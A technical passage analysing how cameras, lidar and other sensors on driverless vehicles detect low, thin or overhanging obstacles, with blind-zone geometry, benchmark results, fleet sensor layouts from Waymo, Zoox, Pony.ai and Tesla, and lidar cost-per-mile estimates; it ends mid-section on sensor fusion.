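Cameras depend on external light. *Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion* reports that they typically struggle at about 2.5 lux, depending on the sensor and the task. Headlights help in front of the car, but its sides get much less light. Sun glare can wash out part of the image, and a dense shadow can look like an object or hide one.

Exterior cameras also collect mud, snow and water, and a small patch on the lens can hide an entire bollard. The software needs a check to detect when part of the view is blocked. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a recall to restore this check for the cameras in the pillars between the front and rear doors.

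Even with a clean lens in daylight, a windshield camera can't see the road just in front of the car. If the camera is 1.4 meters above the road and the front edge of the hood is 2 meters ahead of it and 0.8 meters high, the hood hides the first 2.7 meters of road beyond the bumper. The top of a 15-centimeter curb then disappears from view at 2.2 meters from the bumper, and the top of a 50-centimeter bollard at 1 meter. Both distances are longer than the 0.85 meters needed to stop from 5 km/h, so the car has to store the obstacle's position or use a camera in the bumper.

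### Lidar: the gaps between beams

Lidar emits its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it. Its main limit with low obstacles is the angle between neighboring beams. At 93 meters, beams 0.1° apart are about 16 centimeters apart in height, so a 15-centimeter object receives one scan line or none. Many research vehicles use coarser sensors. The short-range Ouster OS1 on the TruckDrive truck, for example, covers 45° vertically, or about 0.35° per beam in its 128-beam version.

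| Distance to a 15 cm object | Camera pixels (32 per degree) | Lidar lines at 0.1° | Lidar lines at 0.35° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 55 | 17 or 18 | 4 or 5 |
| 23 m | 12 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 50 m | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 93 m | 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

A single scan line on an object may not be enough to detect it, because the software still has to separate the object from the road. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, worked out exactly when one common filter, Depth Clustering, succeeds. The filter moves up each column of lidar points and checks the slope from one point to the next. It always detects an obstacle that has two points on an upright face, because the slope between them is vertical. With one point, it succeeds only if the slope from the last road point to that point exceeds a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10°.

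For a lidar mounted 2 meters above the road with beams 0.1° apart, the scan lines meet the road 7 to 8 meters apart at a distance of 93 meters. A line hits the 15-centimeter object in about 92% of its possible positions, but the slope from the last road point to the hit exceeds 10° in only about 3% of those positions. This filter would therefore usually discard the object as road even when the lidar had measured it. Keeping half of the hits would require a threshold of about 1°, and ordinary dips in the road would then also count as obstacles.

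Bansal and colleagues tested the method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the filter had found those too, and that most had inaccurate labels. The result is strong, but the labeled obstacles were mainly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so it isn't evidence about debris or curbs.

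Combining several scans adds lines in new places and helps find small objects. But at ten scans a second, a car going 110 km/h travels 3 meters during each extra scan.

Some lidars can't measure an obstacle's height. The test vehicle in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used lidars with a low, flat scanning pattern, so its software assigned every obstacle an assumed height of 1.6 meters. That was adequate for finding construction barriers, but it would give a curb the same height.

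### Thin, dark and shiny surfaces

Even a good lidar gets few points from slender objects. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a study of roadside sensors, a bicycle about 20 meters away returned roughly as many points as a car at 40 meters. A chain is much thinner than a bicycle. If a chain is 1 centimeter thick and perfectly level, and the scan lines are 4 centimeters apart at 23 meters, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that a line will hit it. Real beams have width, so they hit the chain more often than this, but in those extra hits only part of the pulse strikes it.

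Most chains sag, which helps lidar detect them. A chain that sags 20 centimeters in the middle crosses about five scan lines at 23 meters. Each crossing may still produce only a few points, and software that removes isolated points as noise could delete them.

Lidars that continuously change their scanning pattern fill such gaps over time. In *Avoiding dynamic small obstacles with onboard sensing and computating on aerial robots* (2021), a drone's lidar detected a 9-millimeter bar after 20 milliseconds of scanning, and the image of the bar then became sharper. A car at 50 km/h moves less than 30 centimeters in 20 milliseconds, so the delay is acceptable. It is harder to say at what distance the method still works.

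Lidar's range depends on how reflective the surface is. For an object larger than the beam, the returned energy is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that reaches 200 meters on a surface that reflects 80% of the light therefore reaches about 50 meters on one that reflects 5%, such as black rubber. The return from a thin chain falls faster with distance because the beam widens and a smaller share of it strikes the chain.

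Very shiny surfaces can be as hard for lidar to detect as dark ones. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) describes how the front of a car with no license plate there returned a single lidar point at 30 to 50 meters. The researchers suspect that it reflected the laser away like a mirror. The same lidar detected a stop sign and the rear of a car with a license plate at about 114 meters, because the sign and the plate reflect light back toward its source. A test that uses only road signs or license plates will overestimate the range at which lidar can detect a bare metal gate.

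Rain, fog and snow scatter lidar pulses, which creates false points and shortens the range, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes. Spray from a truck's wheels has a similar effect and stays close to the road, where low obstacles are. Software that removes low, scattered points to filter out spray may remove debris too.

### The shadow around a roof lidar

A lidar on the roof has a good view over traffic but a poor one close to the car. In Bansal and colleagues' example, the lidar is 2.18 meters above the road, and its lowest beam meets the road 6.7 meters away. If the lidar is 2 meters behind the front bumper, it doesn't measure the first 4.7 meters of road ahead of the car. It misses a 15-centimeter curb closer than about 4.2 meters to the bumper, and a 50-centimeter bollard closer than about 3.2 meters.

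Better resolution doesn't remove this shadow. *Can you see me now?* (2024) simulated roof lidars with 32, 64 and 128 beams and the same vertical field of view. The number of beams made little difference to detection close to the car, but at longer distances the 32-beam sensor quickly became worse than the other two.

A steeper lowest beam would shrink the shadow until the roof or hood blocked the beam. Designers therefore add lidars lower on the body, as Waymo does at the front, rear and sides. Before counting misses, Bansal and colleagues excluded the shadow from their evaluation, which removed 5,194 of the 98,224 labeled obstacles.

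### Recent tests on unexpected obstacles

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). *Lost and Found* (2016), the first camera dataset devoted to the problem, contains 112 stereo videos from around Stuttgart with 37 types of obstacle (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, 2025).

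Three recent studies measure how well current software finds objects absent from its training data. Nekrasov and colleagues placed buckets, chairs, a computer monitor and other objects on quiet roads and recorded them with a 128-beam lidar. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) did the same with boxes, ladders, wooden boards and shopping carts, and included recordings made at night and in rain and snow. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested camera methods on several datasets, including Lost and Found.

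| Test | Sensor | Obstacles and distance | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov and colleagues | Lidar | Mostly under 1 m high, within 50 m, at least 5 lidar points | Found 26% of objects |
| Yan and colleagues | Lidar, with or without cameras | Mixed sizes, all distances combined | Found 95% of obstacle points while wrongly flagging 33% of other points |
| Rai and colleagues | Camera | Lost and Found obstacles, all distances combined | Found 95% of obstacle pixels while wrongly flagging 6% of other pixels |

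False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. In the lidar test by Nekrasov and colleagues, the method that found 26% of the objects also reported about 90 false objects for every correct one, judging by its scores. A more cautious method found 17%, with about 12 false objects for every correct one. In Yan and colleagues' test, the unknown objects make up only about 300 points in an average scan. If a scan has 100,000 points, wrongly flagging 33% of the others gives about 33,000 false points. The camera result is better, but obstacles fill less than 1% of the pixels in that test, so there are still about nine false pixels for every correct one.

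Nekrasov and colleagues count a detection only if the software labels the object as unknown and outlines it fairly accurately, so these figures don't mean that a car would hit three-quarters of the objects in its path. In one of their examples, the software confidently labeled a chair on the road as a vehicle. That counts as a miss, but a car would probably brake for the chair anyway. Labeling an object as road is much more dangerous, but the overall scores don't separate the two errors.

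In other respects, the tests are too easy. The rule requiring at least five lidar points removes the objects that are hardest to detect, and 50 meters is too short for highway speeds. But most of the results come from single scans or images, while a car can combine evidence from several. A designer can use these scores to compare methods, but still needs separate detection rates for a 15-centimeter block at 23 and 93 meters.

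Adding cameras to lidar gave no consistent improvement in Yan and colleagues' tests. For one network, it raised the score for recognizing familiar objects from 35% to 48% on scenes without unknown objects, but lowered it from 31% to 28% on the test scenes that contained them. It also made that network worse at detecting unknown objects. The camera features seem to have helped the network learn its training scenes in ways that didn't fully transfer to the test scenes.

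Distance reduced camera performance more than lidar performance in Ghilotti and colleagues' tests on highway objects of all sizes. A camera-only network that located objects in three dimensions scored 36% within 50 meters but only 0.3% at 150 to 250 meters, while a lidar network fell from 30% to 22% over the same distances. The long-range lidar data evidently helped, but the maps that such networks build can still lose small objects. One driving network in the study divided an area 250 meters square into cells 1.25 meters wide, each much larger than a brick.

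### Tesla's replacement of ultrasonic sensors

Tesla tested the limits of cameras on a large scale when it stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors. It announced in October 2022 that the change would start with the Model 3 and Model Y in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. The Model S and Model X were to follow in 2023. Tesla had already begun dropping radar in 2021 because it believed conflicting radar data could make a camera system worse.

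According to Electrek's *Tesla announces it's moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022), Tesla said that a camera-based "occupancy network" would replace the sensors' measurements, see farther and distinguish between objects. Ultrasonic sensors are poor at both of these last two tasks. Cost may also have played a part, although the saving was modest. Torque News cites an estimate from Munro Live, which analyzes the cost of car parts, that the sensors cost Tesla about $114 per car.

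The sensors were removed before their replacement was ready, so new cars came without Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects, and without Autopark, Summon and Smart Summon, which move the car automatically. Automatic emergency braking and the other main driver-assistance features remained.

Park Assist began to return in March 2023, apparently only in the United States and Canada at first, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out Park Assist distance-measurement features in cars without ultrasonic sensors*. The features that move the car did not return until 2024, and US regulators later investigated crashes involving Smart Summon. Warning a driver is easier than moving the car because the driver can look out of the window and correct an error.

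The return of the features shows that cameras can support them, but not how accurately. Tesla's Park Assist manual also warns about thin and protruding objects, but it covers cars with and without ultrasonic sensors, so the warning doesn't show which system works better.

### How an occupancy network represents an unnamed object

An ordinary detection network detects objects on a fixed list, such as cars and pedestrians. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that something fills each one. It can mark a fallen ladder as occupied space even if it has no category for ladders. If the cells are stacked vertically, it can mark a dock edge as filled and the space underneath as empty.

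To do this, the software uses each camera's position and angle to work out which pixels correspond to a given cell. It combines the features the network extracted from those pixels, often adding features from earlier images after correcting for the car's movement. The network then estimates whether the cell is filled. During training, developers compare its estimates with a more accurate map, often made with lidar.

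*Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion* describes a flat version of this idea for reversing. The network outputs only two classes, obstacle and background, but it learned what an obstacle looks like from a dataset with about eight kinds, including pillars, cartons and wooden boxes. Having a general obstacle class therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will recognize a chain.

Cell size is another limit. If the cells are 30 centimeters high, a 15-centimeter block fills half the height of the lowest layer, which also contains the road surface. Smaller cells separate the block from the road better but need more memory and computation. A chain fills only a tiny part of any practical cell, so developers have to train the network to mark a cell as occupied even when it is almost empty.

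The network also needs the obstacle to look different from its background. A gray chain in front of gray asphalt at dusk may change only a few pixels, and by less than the camera's noise. Without other cues, the network will probably mark the space as free, because the space above a road is usually free in its training data. A larger obstacle, such as a white dock edge in front of a white wall, presents the same problem. Earlier images can help if they showed the obstacle in better light or from another angle.

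## Placing sensors around a Level 4 vehicle, and the cost

Every kind of sensor misses some low or overhanging obstacles, so a Level 4 vehicle needs sensors with overlapping fields of view. It also has to stay safe when one sensor fails. The 360-degree coverage that operators often describe is only horizontal, so a car that has it can still have a blind zone at curb height just in front of its bumper.

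### Drawing the coverage

A designer can find most blind zones with a set of drawings before anyone builds the car:

1. Draw the vehicle from above at several heights, for example 0.1 meters for a low curb, 0.5 meters for a short bollard and 1.2 meters for a dock edge.
2. On each drawing, mark the area that each sensor covers at that height, then subtract whatever the roof, hood or bumper hides.
3. Mark the areas that no sensor covers, and those that only one type of sensor covers.
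4. Remove one sensor and redraw, then put it back and remove the next. Do the same for any computer, cable or power supply that several sensors share.

Where the sensor's vertical angle sets the limit, the formula for ultrasonic beams also gives the distance at which coverage begins. Where the body blocks the view, coverage begins at this distance from the body:

```
d = x · (e − h) / (s − e)
```

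Here *s* is the sensor's height and *h* is the height of the drawing. The edge of the body that blocks the view is at height *e* and a horizontal distance *x* from the sensor.

This example uses an imaginary box-shaped shuttle, 4.6 meters long, 1.9 meters wide and 1.6 meters tall. A long-range lidar is mounted over the middle of the roof, 2 meters above the road. Each of the four sides has a short-range lidar at a height of 0.6 meters, which covers 45° above and below the horizontal, and a wide-angle camera at 1.5 meters, which covers down to 60° below the horizontal. Radars in the front and rear bumpers, at 0.5 meters, cover 10° above and below the horizontal. The table shows where coverage begins straight ahead of the front bumper.

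| Sensor | At 0.1 m | At 0.5 m | At 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof lidar | 8.6 m | 6.3 m | 2.3 m |
| Front short-range lidar | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |
| Front camera | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| Front radar | 2.3 m | 0 m | 4.0 m |

At a height of 0.1 meters, no sensor covers the first half meter in front of the lidar, and only the lidar covers the next 30 centimeters. The radar's 2.3 meters should matter little at this height, because low objects return weak echoes. At 1.2 meters, only the camera covers a dock edge between 0.2 and 0.6 meters away.

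Removing the front short-range lidar extends the low blind zone to 0.8 meters. It also means that only the camera can detect the dock edge at distances up to 2.3 meters, which include the 0.85 meters the shuttle needs to stop from 5 km/h. At night, the shuttle could then miss a white dock in front of a white wall. If the camera is removed instead, the lidar still covers the dock edge from 0.6 meters outward, so the shuttle can stop in time.

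Losing the roof lidar doesn't affect coverage near the bumper, but it removes the only long-range lidar. If the short-range lidars can detect a low object 20 meters away, the shuttle has to slow to about 46 km/h to stop within that distance. That speed may be enough to reach a safe place to park. A sensible rule is to require full coverage before the vehicle sets off, but to accept less for the few minutes it needs to pull over.

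The half-meter blind zone exists even when everything works, so a box left against the bumper could go unnoticed. Tilting the short-range lidar down by 15° shrinks the zone to 0.3 meters, but the lidar then stops detecting the dock edge at a distance of 1 meter instead of 0.6. A small camera in the bumper or a row of ultrasonic sensors would be a better fix, since either can check the space without reducing the lidar's view of the dock.

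These drawings show only where a sensor has a clear line of sight. A chain at 0.6 meters is well inside the lidar's field of view but may still return too little light for the lidar to detect it.

### Roof, corner and bumper positions

A roof sensor sees over parked cars and farther over a crest, but the roof blocks its view of a wide area around the body. On the imaginary shuttle, this blind zone reaches 8.6 meters ahead at curb height but only 3.6 meters to each side, because the side edges of the roof are closer to the lidar. A sensor in the middle of the roof also sees around corners late. If a wall hides the cross street, the front of the shuttle has to move 2.3 meters past the wall before the roof lidar can see along the street.

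A bumper sensor has almost no blind area in front of it, but it is exposed to spray and mud and is likely to be hit first in a parking knock.

Sensors at the corners can cover more area than the same number placed at the middles of the sides. A sensor in the middle of a flat side can cover at most 180°, while one that sticks out slightly from a corner can cover 270°. The sketch shows how many of four sensors cover each area around the vehicle.

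```
    middle of each side            corners
      (180° each)               (270° each)

      2  |  1  |  2             3  |  2  |  3
     ----+--S--+----           ----C-----C----
      1  S car S  1             2  | car |  2
     ----+--S--+----           ----C-----C----
      2  |  1  |  2             3  |  2  |  3
```

If the front sensor in the left-hand layout fails, nothing covers the area directly ahead. In the right-hand layout, one sensor still does.

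The drawing from above doesn't show how coverage changes with height. If each corner sensor is 1.5 meters up and sees down to 60° below the horizontal, it can't detect anything at curb height within 0.8 meters of the point directly below it, so neighboring sensors have to cover that spot. If the front left sensor fails, part of the new blind zone is in front of the right corner, underneath a sensor that still works. The designer therefore has to repeat the removal test at every height.

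### The space beneath the car

Outward-facing sensors don't cover the space under the vehicle's body. Something can roll or crawl under the car while it is parked, or end up there after a collision. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who had ended up beneath it this way. Waymo's descriptions of its fifth- and sixth-generation sensors mention coverage close to the vehicle, but not beneath it.

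The cheapest protection is software that keeps a record of any object that disappears beside the car's body until a sensor detects it coming out. Detecting objects that arrive while the car is parked requires either leaving the near-field sensors on or inspecting that space before the car leaves.

A camera under the front edge could do that, but the gap beneath the car is very low. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists a ground clearance of 144 millimeters for the company's two-seat robotaxi. For a camera 14 centimeters above flat ground, an object 10 centimeters tall and 1 meter away hides the 2.5 meters of ground behind it. Two cameras facing each other from opposite ends would reduce the hidden area, but both would be in one of the dirtiest places on the car.

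### Waymo's move to fewer cameras

Waymo's fifth-generation vehicle, a modified Jaguar I-PACE, has 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports a 42% reduction, from 40 sensors to 23. About 300 of the sixth-generation vehicles, called the Ojai, were carrying paying passengers by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

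The new cameras have 17 megapixels each, which Waymo says lets it cover the surroundings with fewer cameras than it would need at 5 or 8 megapixels. If all 13 have that resolution, they total 221 megapixels, about as many as 28 cameras with 8 megapixels each, so the vehicle may have lost few pixels or none.

Removing cameras, however, leaves the vehicle with fewer viewpoints. Each remaining camera covers a larger share of the surroundings, so mud on one lens hides more. Higher resolution doesn't help a camera see past the hood or under its own mounting, and it helps only modestly with distant debris. Over the same field of view, a 17-megapixel camera puts about 1.4 times as many pixels across an object as an 8-megapixel camera does, so a 15-centimeter object at 93 meters spans 4 pixels instead of 3.

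Short-range lidars make up for some of this. Waymo uses them to add accurate distances to camera images, and it mentions pedestrians, cyclists and opening car doors as cases where centimeters matter. They also work in darkness. In the fifth generation, Waymo placed four of them around the sides of the vehicle, in addition to the one on the roof. If one of the sixth generation's four lidars is still the long-range unit on the roof, only three are left for the perimeter. Those three could still cover all four sides if Waymo moved them to corners or widened their view, but an assessor would need the coverage drawings, not just the sensor count, to confirm that.

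### Zoox, Pony.ai and Tesla

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel that can drive in either direction. It has identical sensor pods at all four corners. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) reports that each pod has a 270° field of view, and that at least two pods, and often three, cover every area around the vehicle. Those numbers match the corner layout in the sketch. If one pod fails, some areas will be covered by only one pod.

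A Zoox employee told The Robot Report that the pods contain lidar, cameras and long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat. The infrared sensors help find a person or an animal in the dark, but they are less useful for a chain or a curb, which is usually close to the temperature of its surroundings. The vehicle also has radar. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) gives the sensors' range as more than 150 meters in all directions, while Zoox (2025), in a letter to California regulators, gives it as 200 meters. Neither document gives the number of sensors or how close to the ground their coverage begins.

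Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, uses more lidars and fewer radars than Waymo. Its seventh-generation robotaxi has 9 lidars, 14 cameras, 4 radars, 4 microphones, 2 water sensors and a collision sensor, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025* (2025). A collision sensor is useful in any driverless vehicle because it can at least stop the car after it hits something the other sensors missed. Gasgoo describes the coverage as free of blind spots but gives no heights.

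Tesla's Cybercab is the main exception to this approach. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes it as having eight cameras, no lidar and no radar. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* confirms cameras on the front fenders, a useful position for seeing around corners.

| Vehicle | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |
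| Pony.ai, seventh generation | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Zoox | Yes, number not stated | Yes, number not stated | Yes, number not stated |
| Tesla Cybercab | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 of the procedure for drawing coverage marks every area around the Cybercab as covered by only one type of sensor. Extra cameras can compensate for a broken or dirty lens, but not for darkness or low contrast. The car is also only 1.41 meters tall. If its highest forward camera is 1.3 meters up, the camera first sees a 15-centimeter object over a crest with a 2,000-meter radius from 97 meters away, compared with 114 meters for a sensor 2 meters up. At 110 km/h the car needs 93 meters to stop, which leaves a margin of about 4 meters.

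### Lidar prices in 2025 and 2026

Lidar has the best public price data because several Chinese manufacturers publish their sales. *激光雷达半年考“交卷* (刘, 2026), a newspaper article, gives average prices for Seyond's and Hesai's driver-assistance lidars and Hesai's overall average for early 2026. *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure. For the third quarter, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) reports Hesai's lidar revenue as 978 million yuan, and Hesai's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists shipments of 729,673 units. Dividing revenue by shipments gives an average of 1,340 yuan per unit. Hesai's dollar figures use that filing's exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

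| Period | Lidars | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Seyond, driver assistance | $662 |
| 2024 | Hesai, driver assistance | about $580 |
| 2025 | Seyond, driver assistance | $443 |
| 2025 | Hesai, driver assistance | about $270 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Hesai, all lidars | about $215 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Hesai, all lidars | about $190 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Hesai, all lidars | about $200 |

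These are averages over hundreds of thousands of units, most of them for ordinary cars, and a robotaxi's main lidar can cost much more. The headline of 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026) describes a price drop from $80,000 to $200, but according to the article, expensive spinning lidars are now found mainly on robotaxis and early test vehicles. The headline therefore probably compares two different products.

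Still, cheaper lidars have also improved. The same article mentions a Huawei lidar with 896 lines. If the lines are spread evenly over 25° of elevation, they are 0.028° apart, and about three would hit a 15-centimeter object at 93 meters. According to the article, the cost of newer digital designs no longer rises in proportion to the number of lines.

Low prices can come with reliability problems. 董 describes a recent recall in which variation in a supplier's manufacturing process may have damaged a power chip inside the lidar, causing driver assistance to switch off or fail to start. 董 also quotes industry figures who worry that suppliers under price pressure cut testing first. In a Level 4 fleet, a fault like this could take hundreds of vehicles off the road at once.

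### Prices for radar and complete vehicles

Imaging radar prices are much harder to find. Waymo says that radar chips have become more sensitive and affordable, but gives no price. A designer comparing the cost of imaging radar and lidar will need supplier quotes for the volume the fleet will buy.

Company statements about complete sensor sets are similarly vague. In 2020, Waymo said its fifth-generation sensors cost half as much as the previous generation. It later said the sixth generation had a "significantly reduced cost". Neither statement includes a dollar figure for any generation. In a release carried by AAP, *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, Pony.ai claims a 70% cut in the parts cost of its driving system but also doesn't give the original cost.

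TechNode's *China's Waymo rival Pony.ai slashes self-driving stack cost by 70%* (2025) puts the production cost of a whole Waymo robotaxi at $100,000 to $200,000 and reports Pony.ai's claim that its own vehicles cost 20% to 30% less, which would mean $70,000 to $160,000. A year later, Pony.ai set a target of less than 230,000 yuan, or about $33,000, for the car, driving system and battery together, according to S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026). Either the Waymo estimate was too high for this comparison, or Pony.ai expects to cut its costs by more than half.

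### Sensor cost per mile

A fleet operator cares more about the cost per mile than the purchase price:

```
cost per mile = price / miles driven before replacement
```

Pony.ai bases its parts costs on a service life of 600,000 kilometers (about 373,000 miles), according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). Automotive World reports that Pony.ai's vehicles use Hesai's AT128 lidar. The AT128 cost roughly $400 in 2024, based on The Star's *China’s Hesai to halve lidar prices next year* (2024), which reported that a newer model would sell for under $200, half the AT128's price.

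If the nine lidars on a Pony.ai vehicle cost $400 each, they add up to $3,600, or 1 cent per mile. At $200 each, they would cost half a cent per mile. The complete $33,000 vehicle would cost 9 cents per mile, and a Waymo vehicle at $100,000 to $200,000 would cost 27 to 54 cents per mile if it lasted as many miles.

The lidars' cost per mile depends as much on their lifetime as on their price. At 300 kilometers a day, a taxi takes five and a half years to drive 600,000 kilometers. If the operator replaces the lidars after three years, they cost 1.8 cents per mile instead of 1 cent. If they last the full 600,000 kilometers but the taxi has a passenger for only 60% of its miles, the 1 cent becomes 1.6 cents per paid mile.

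### Everything else the sensors need

The purchase price leaves out much of the cost of keeping sensors working. Operators publish very little about these other costs, so the table below uses round numbers for a hypothetical taxi that drives 300 kilometers a day. Only the lidar price and the lifetime come from published figures.

| Cost | Assumption | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Nine lidars | $400 each, 600,000 km | 1.0 |
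| Electricity for sensors and computing | 1 kW, average speed 25 km/h, $0.15 per kWh | 1.0 |
| Manual cleaning and inspection | 15 minutes a day at $30 an hour | 4.0 |
| Calibration | $300 twice a year | 0.9 |
| Repair of damaged sensors | $1,500 every 50,000 miles | 3.0 |
| Validation | $50 million, shared by 10,000 vehicles | 1.3 |

On these assumptions, fifteen minutes of labor a day costs four times as much as the lidars. Zoox told the California regulator that it conducts "extensive manual daily inspections" in addition to automatic checks, so even a vehicle with no driver has this kind of labor cost. A sensor that is easy to wipe and replace could cost less over its life than one with a lower purchase price.

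Automatic cleaning saves some of that labor but needs pumps, nozzles and fluid. A car that sprays 20 milliliters on each of 12 lenses every 15 minutes uses almost 10 liters over a ten-hour day in the rain. Waymo can change the cleaning equipment to suit colder climates. Camera-only vehicles need cleaning too. Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026) describes washers on the Cybercab's side, door-pillar and rear cameras. According to the rider guide, air may also keep flowing through the cabin to maintain visibility for the car, even when the climate control appears to be off.

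Ice is a bigger problem for lidar than for cameras because a lidar's window is larger. Melting 1 millimeter of ice at −10 °C from a lens 5 centimeters across takes about 640 joules, so a 10-watt heater needs about a minute. A 30 by 10 centimeter lidar window needs 15 times as much energy, so the same heater would take 16 minutes. In practice both take longer because some heat escapes into the air.

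The cameras strongly affect how much computing and wiring the vehicle needs. At 30 images a second and 12 bits per pixel, a 17-megapixel camera produces about 6 gigabits of raw data per second, and 13 of them produce about 80 gigabits per second. Using fewer cameras with higher resolution requires fewer cables and connectors, but each cable has to carry more data, and the computer has to process the images at full resolution to benefit from it. Pony.ai's vehicle uses four Nvidia Orin processors, according to TechNode. The processors also need power and cooling, so the table counts electricity for sensors and computing together.

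Sensor fusion depends on calibration, which measures each sensor's exact position and angle. A technician may have to repeat it after replacing a bumper or windshield, so a minor parking collision can cost far more than the broken part. Corner pods that stick out are easier to hit, but if all four are identical, as on the Zoox vehicle, a depot needs only one kind of spare.

Validation is the hardest cost to see in a single vehicle because much of the work is done once per model. Each new body blocks the sensors' view of different areas, so the operator has to redo the coverage drawings and much of the testing, even if the sensors and software stay the same. If that costs $50 million, it adds $167,000 per vehicle, or 45 cents per mile over the vehicle's life, in a fleet of 300, about the number of Ojais in service in August. The cost per mile falls to 10 cents in a fleet of 1,400, about the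 number of robotaxis Pony.ai reports, and to just over 1 cent in a fleet of 10,000. Fleet size can therefore affect the cost per mile more than any choice of sensor.

### The economic case for using only cameras

When a lidar cost $80,000, leaving it out was an obvious way to save money. Spread over 600,000 kilometers, one such unit costs 21 cents per mile. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar a fool's errand (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). *激光雷达战火为何烧向自研芯片？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes Tesla as the leading representative of the view that lidar is expensive, bulky and only transitional.

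Some of the argument for leaving out lidar still holds. A camera-only car has no lidar windows to heat, needs less calibration and wiring, and is easier to build on an ordinary production line. The savings matter most in cars for private buyers. Nine lidars at $400 each add $3,600 to a car that may last only 200,000 kilometers, or nearly 3 cents per mile, and many owners may never let the car drive unsupervised. Across a million cars, that is $3.6 billion. A company that wants to use the same sensors in its private cars and its robotaxis therefore has a much stronger reason to leave lidar out than a company that only runs taxis.

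The price of lidar is no longer a convincing reason for a taxi fleet to leave it out. At $200, one unit costs about a twentieth of a cent per mile. Even the $3,600 set pays for itself if it prevents one collision costing that much during the vehicle's life, although the extra power, cleaning and repair raise the threshold. Driving into a gate or a loading dock could easily cost more than that in repairs and lost fares. Lidar can only help prevent such a collision if it detects the obstacle, so its position and the filtering of its data matter more than another price cut.

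Private cars are also starting to carry several lidars. The July article by 刘 mentions a Chinese SUV with four and another with six, including short-range units and one inside the cabin. Hesai reports new orders from two carmakers for lidars that cover blind spots. If these orders grow, robotaxi operators will be able to buy near-field lidars at prices set by a much larger market. The same applies to imaging radar if carmakers adopt it in large numbers.

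Tesla also has an argument that doesn't depend on price. Notebookcheck reports that at the Cybercab's launch, the company pointed to a million unsupervised robotaxi miles and said that no sensor alone can predict what will happen next on the road. That is true, but a car has to detect an obstacle before it can predict anything about it, and a stationary obstacle such as a chain has no motion to predict. A million miles also provides little evidence about rare obstacles. If a taxi comes across a chain in its path once every 100,000 miles, the fleet would have met about ten.

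Waymo's chief executive takes the opposite position, according to the title of TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion too, because it has spent years developing its own lidar and radar. The prices support Waymo's position for taxis, but they don't show whether software can use the extra measurements well, or whether conflicts between sensors cancel out some of the benefit.

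## Combining the measurements

A vehicle's different kinds of sensors each measure the same space incompletely, at different times and from different positions. Sensor fusion combines these measurements into one estimate of the surroundings. It can detect an obstacle that every sensor picks up only weakly, provided each sensor's filtering keeps the weak signals and the software assigns them to the same location.

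### Complementary and redundant coverage

Two sensors complement each other when one detects what the other cannot. They are redundant when each can detect the same object on its own. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds a third relationship, cooperation, in which two sensors together measure something that neither can measure well alone.

Suppose an object is 50 meters away. A radar measures its distance to within 20 centimeters, but its azimuth only to within 1°, or 87 centimeters sideways. A camera measures the azimuth to within 0.05°, or 4 centimeters, but its distance estimate could be off by 5 meters. Combining the radar's distance with the camera's azimuth locates the object to within 20 centimeters in distance and 4 centimeters sideways.

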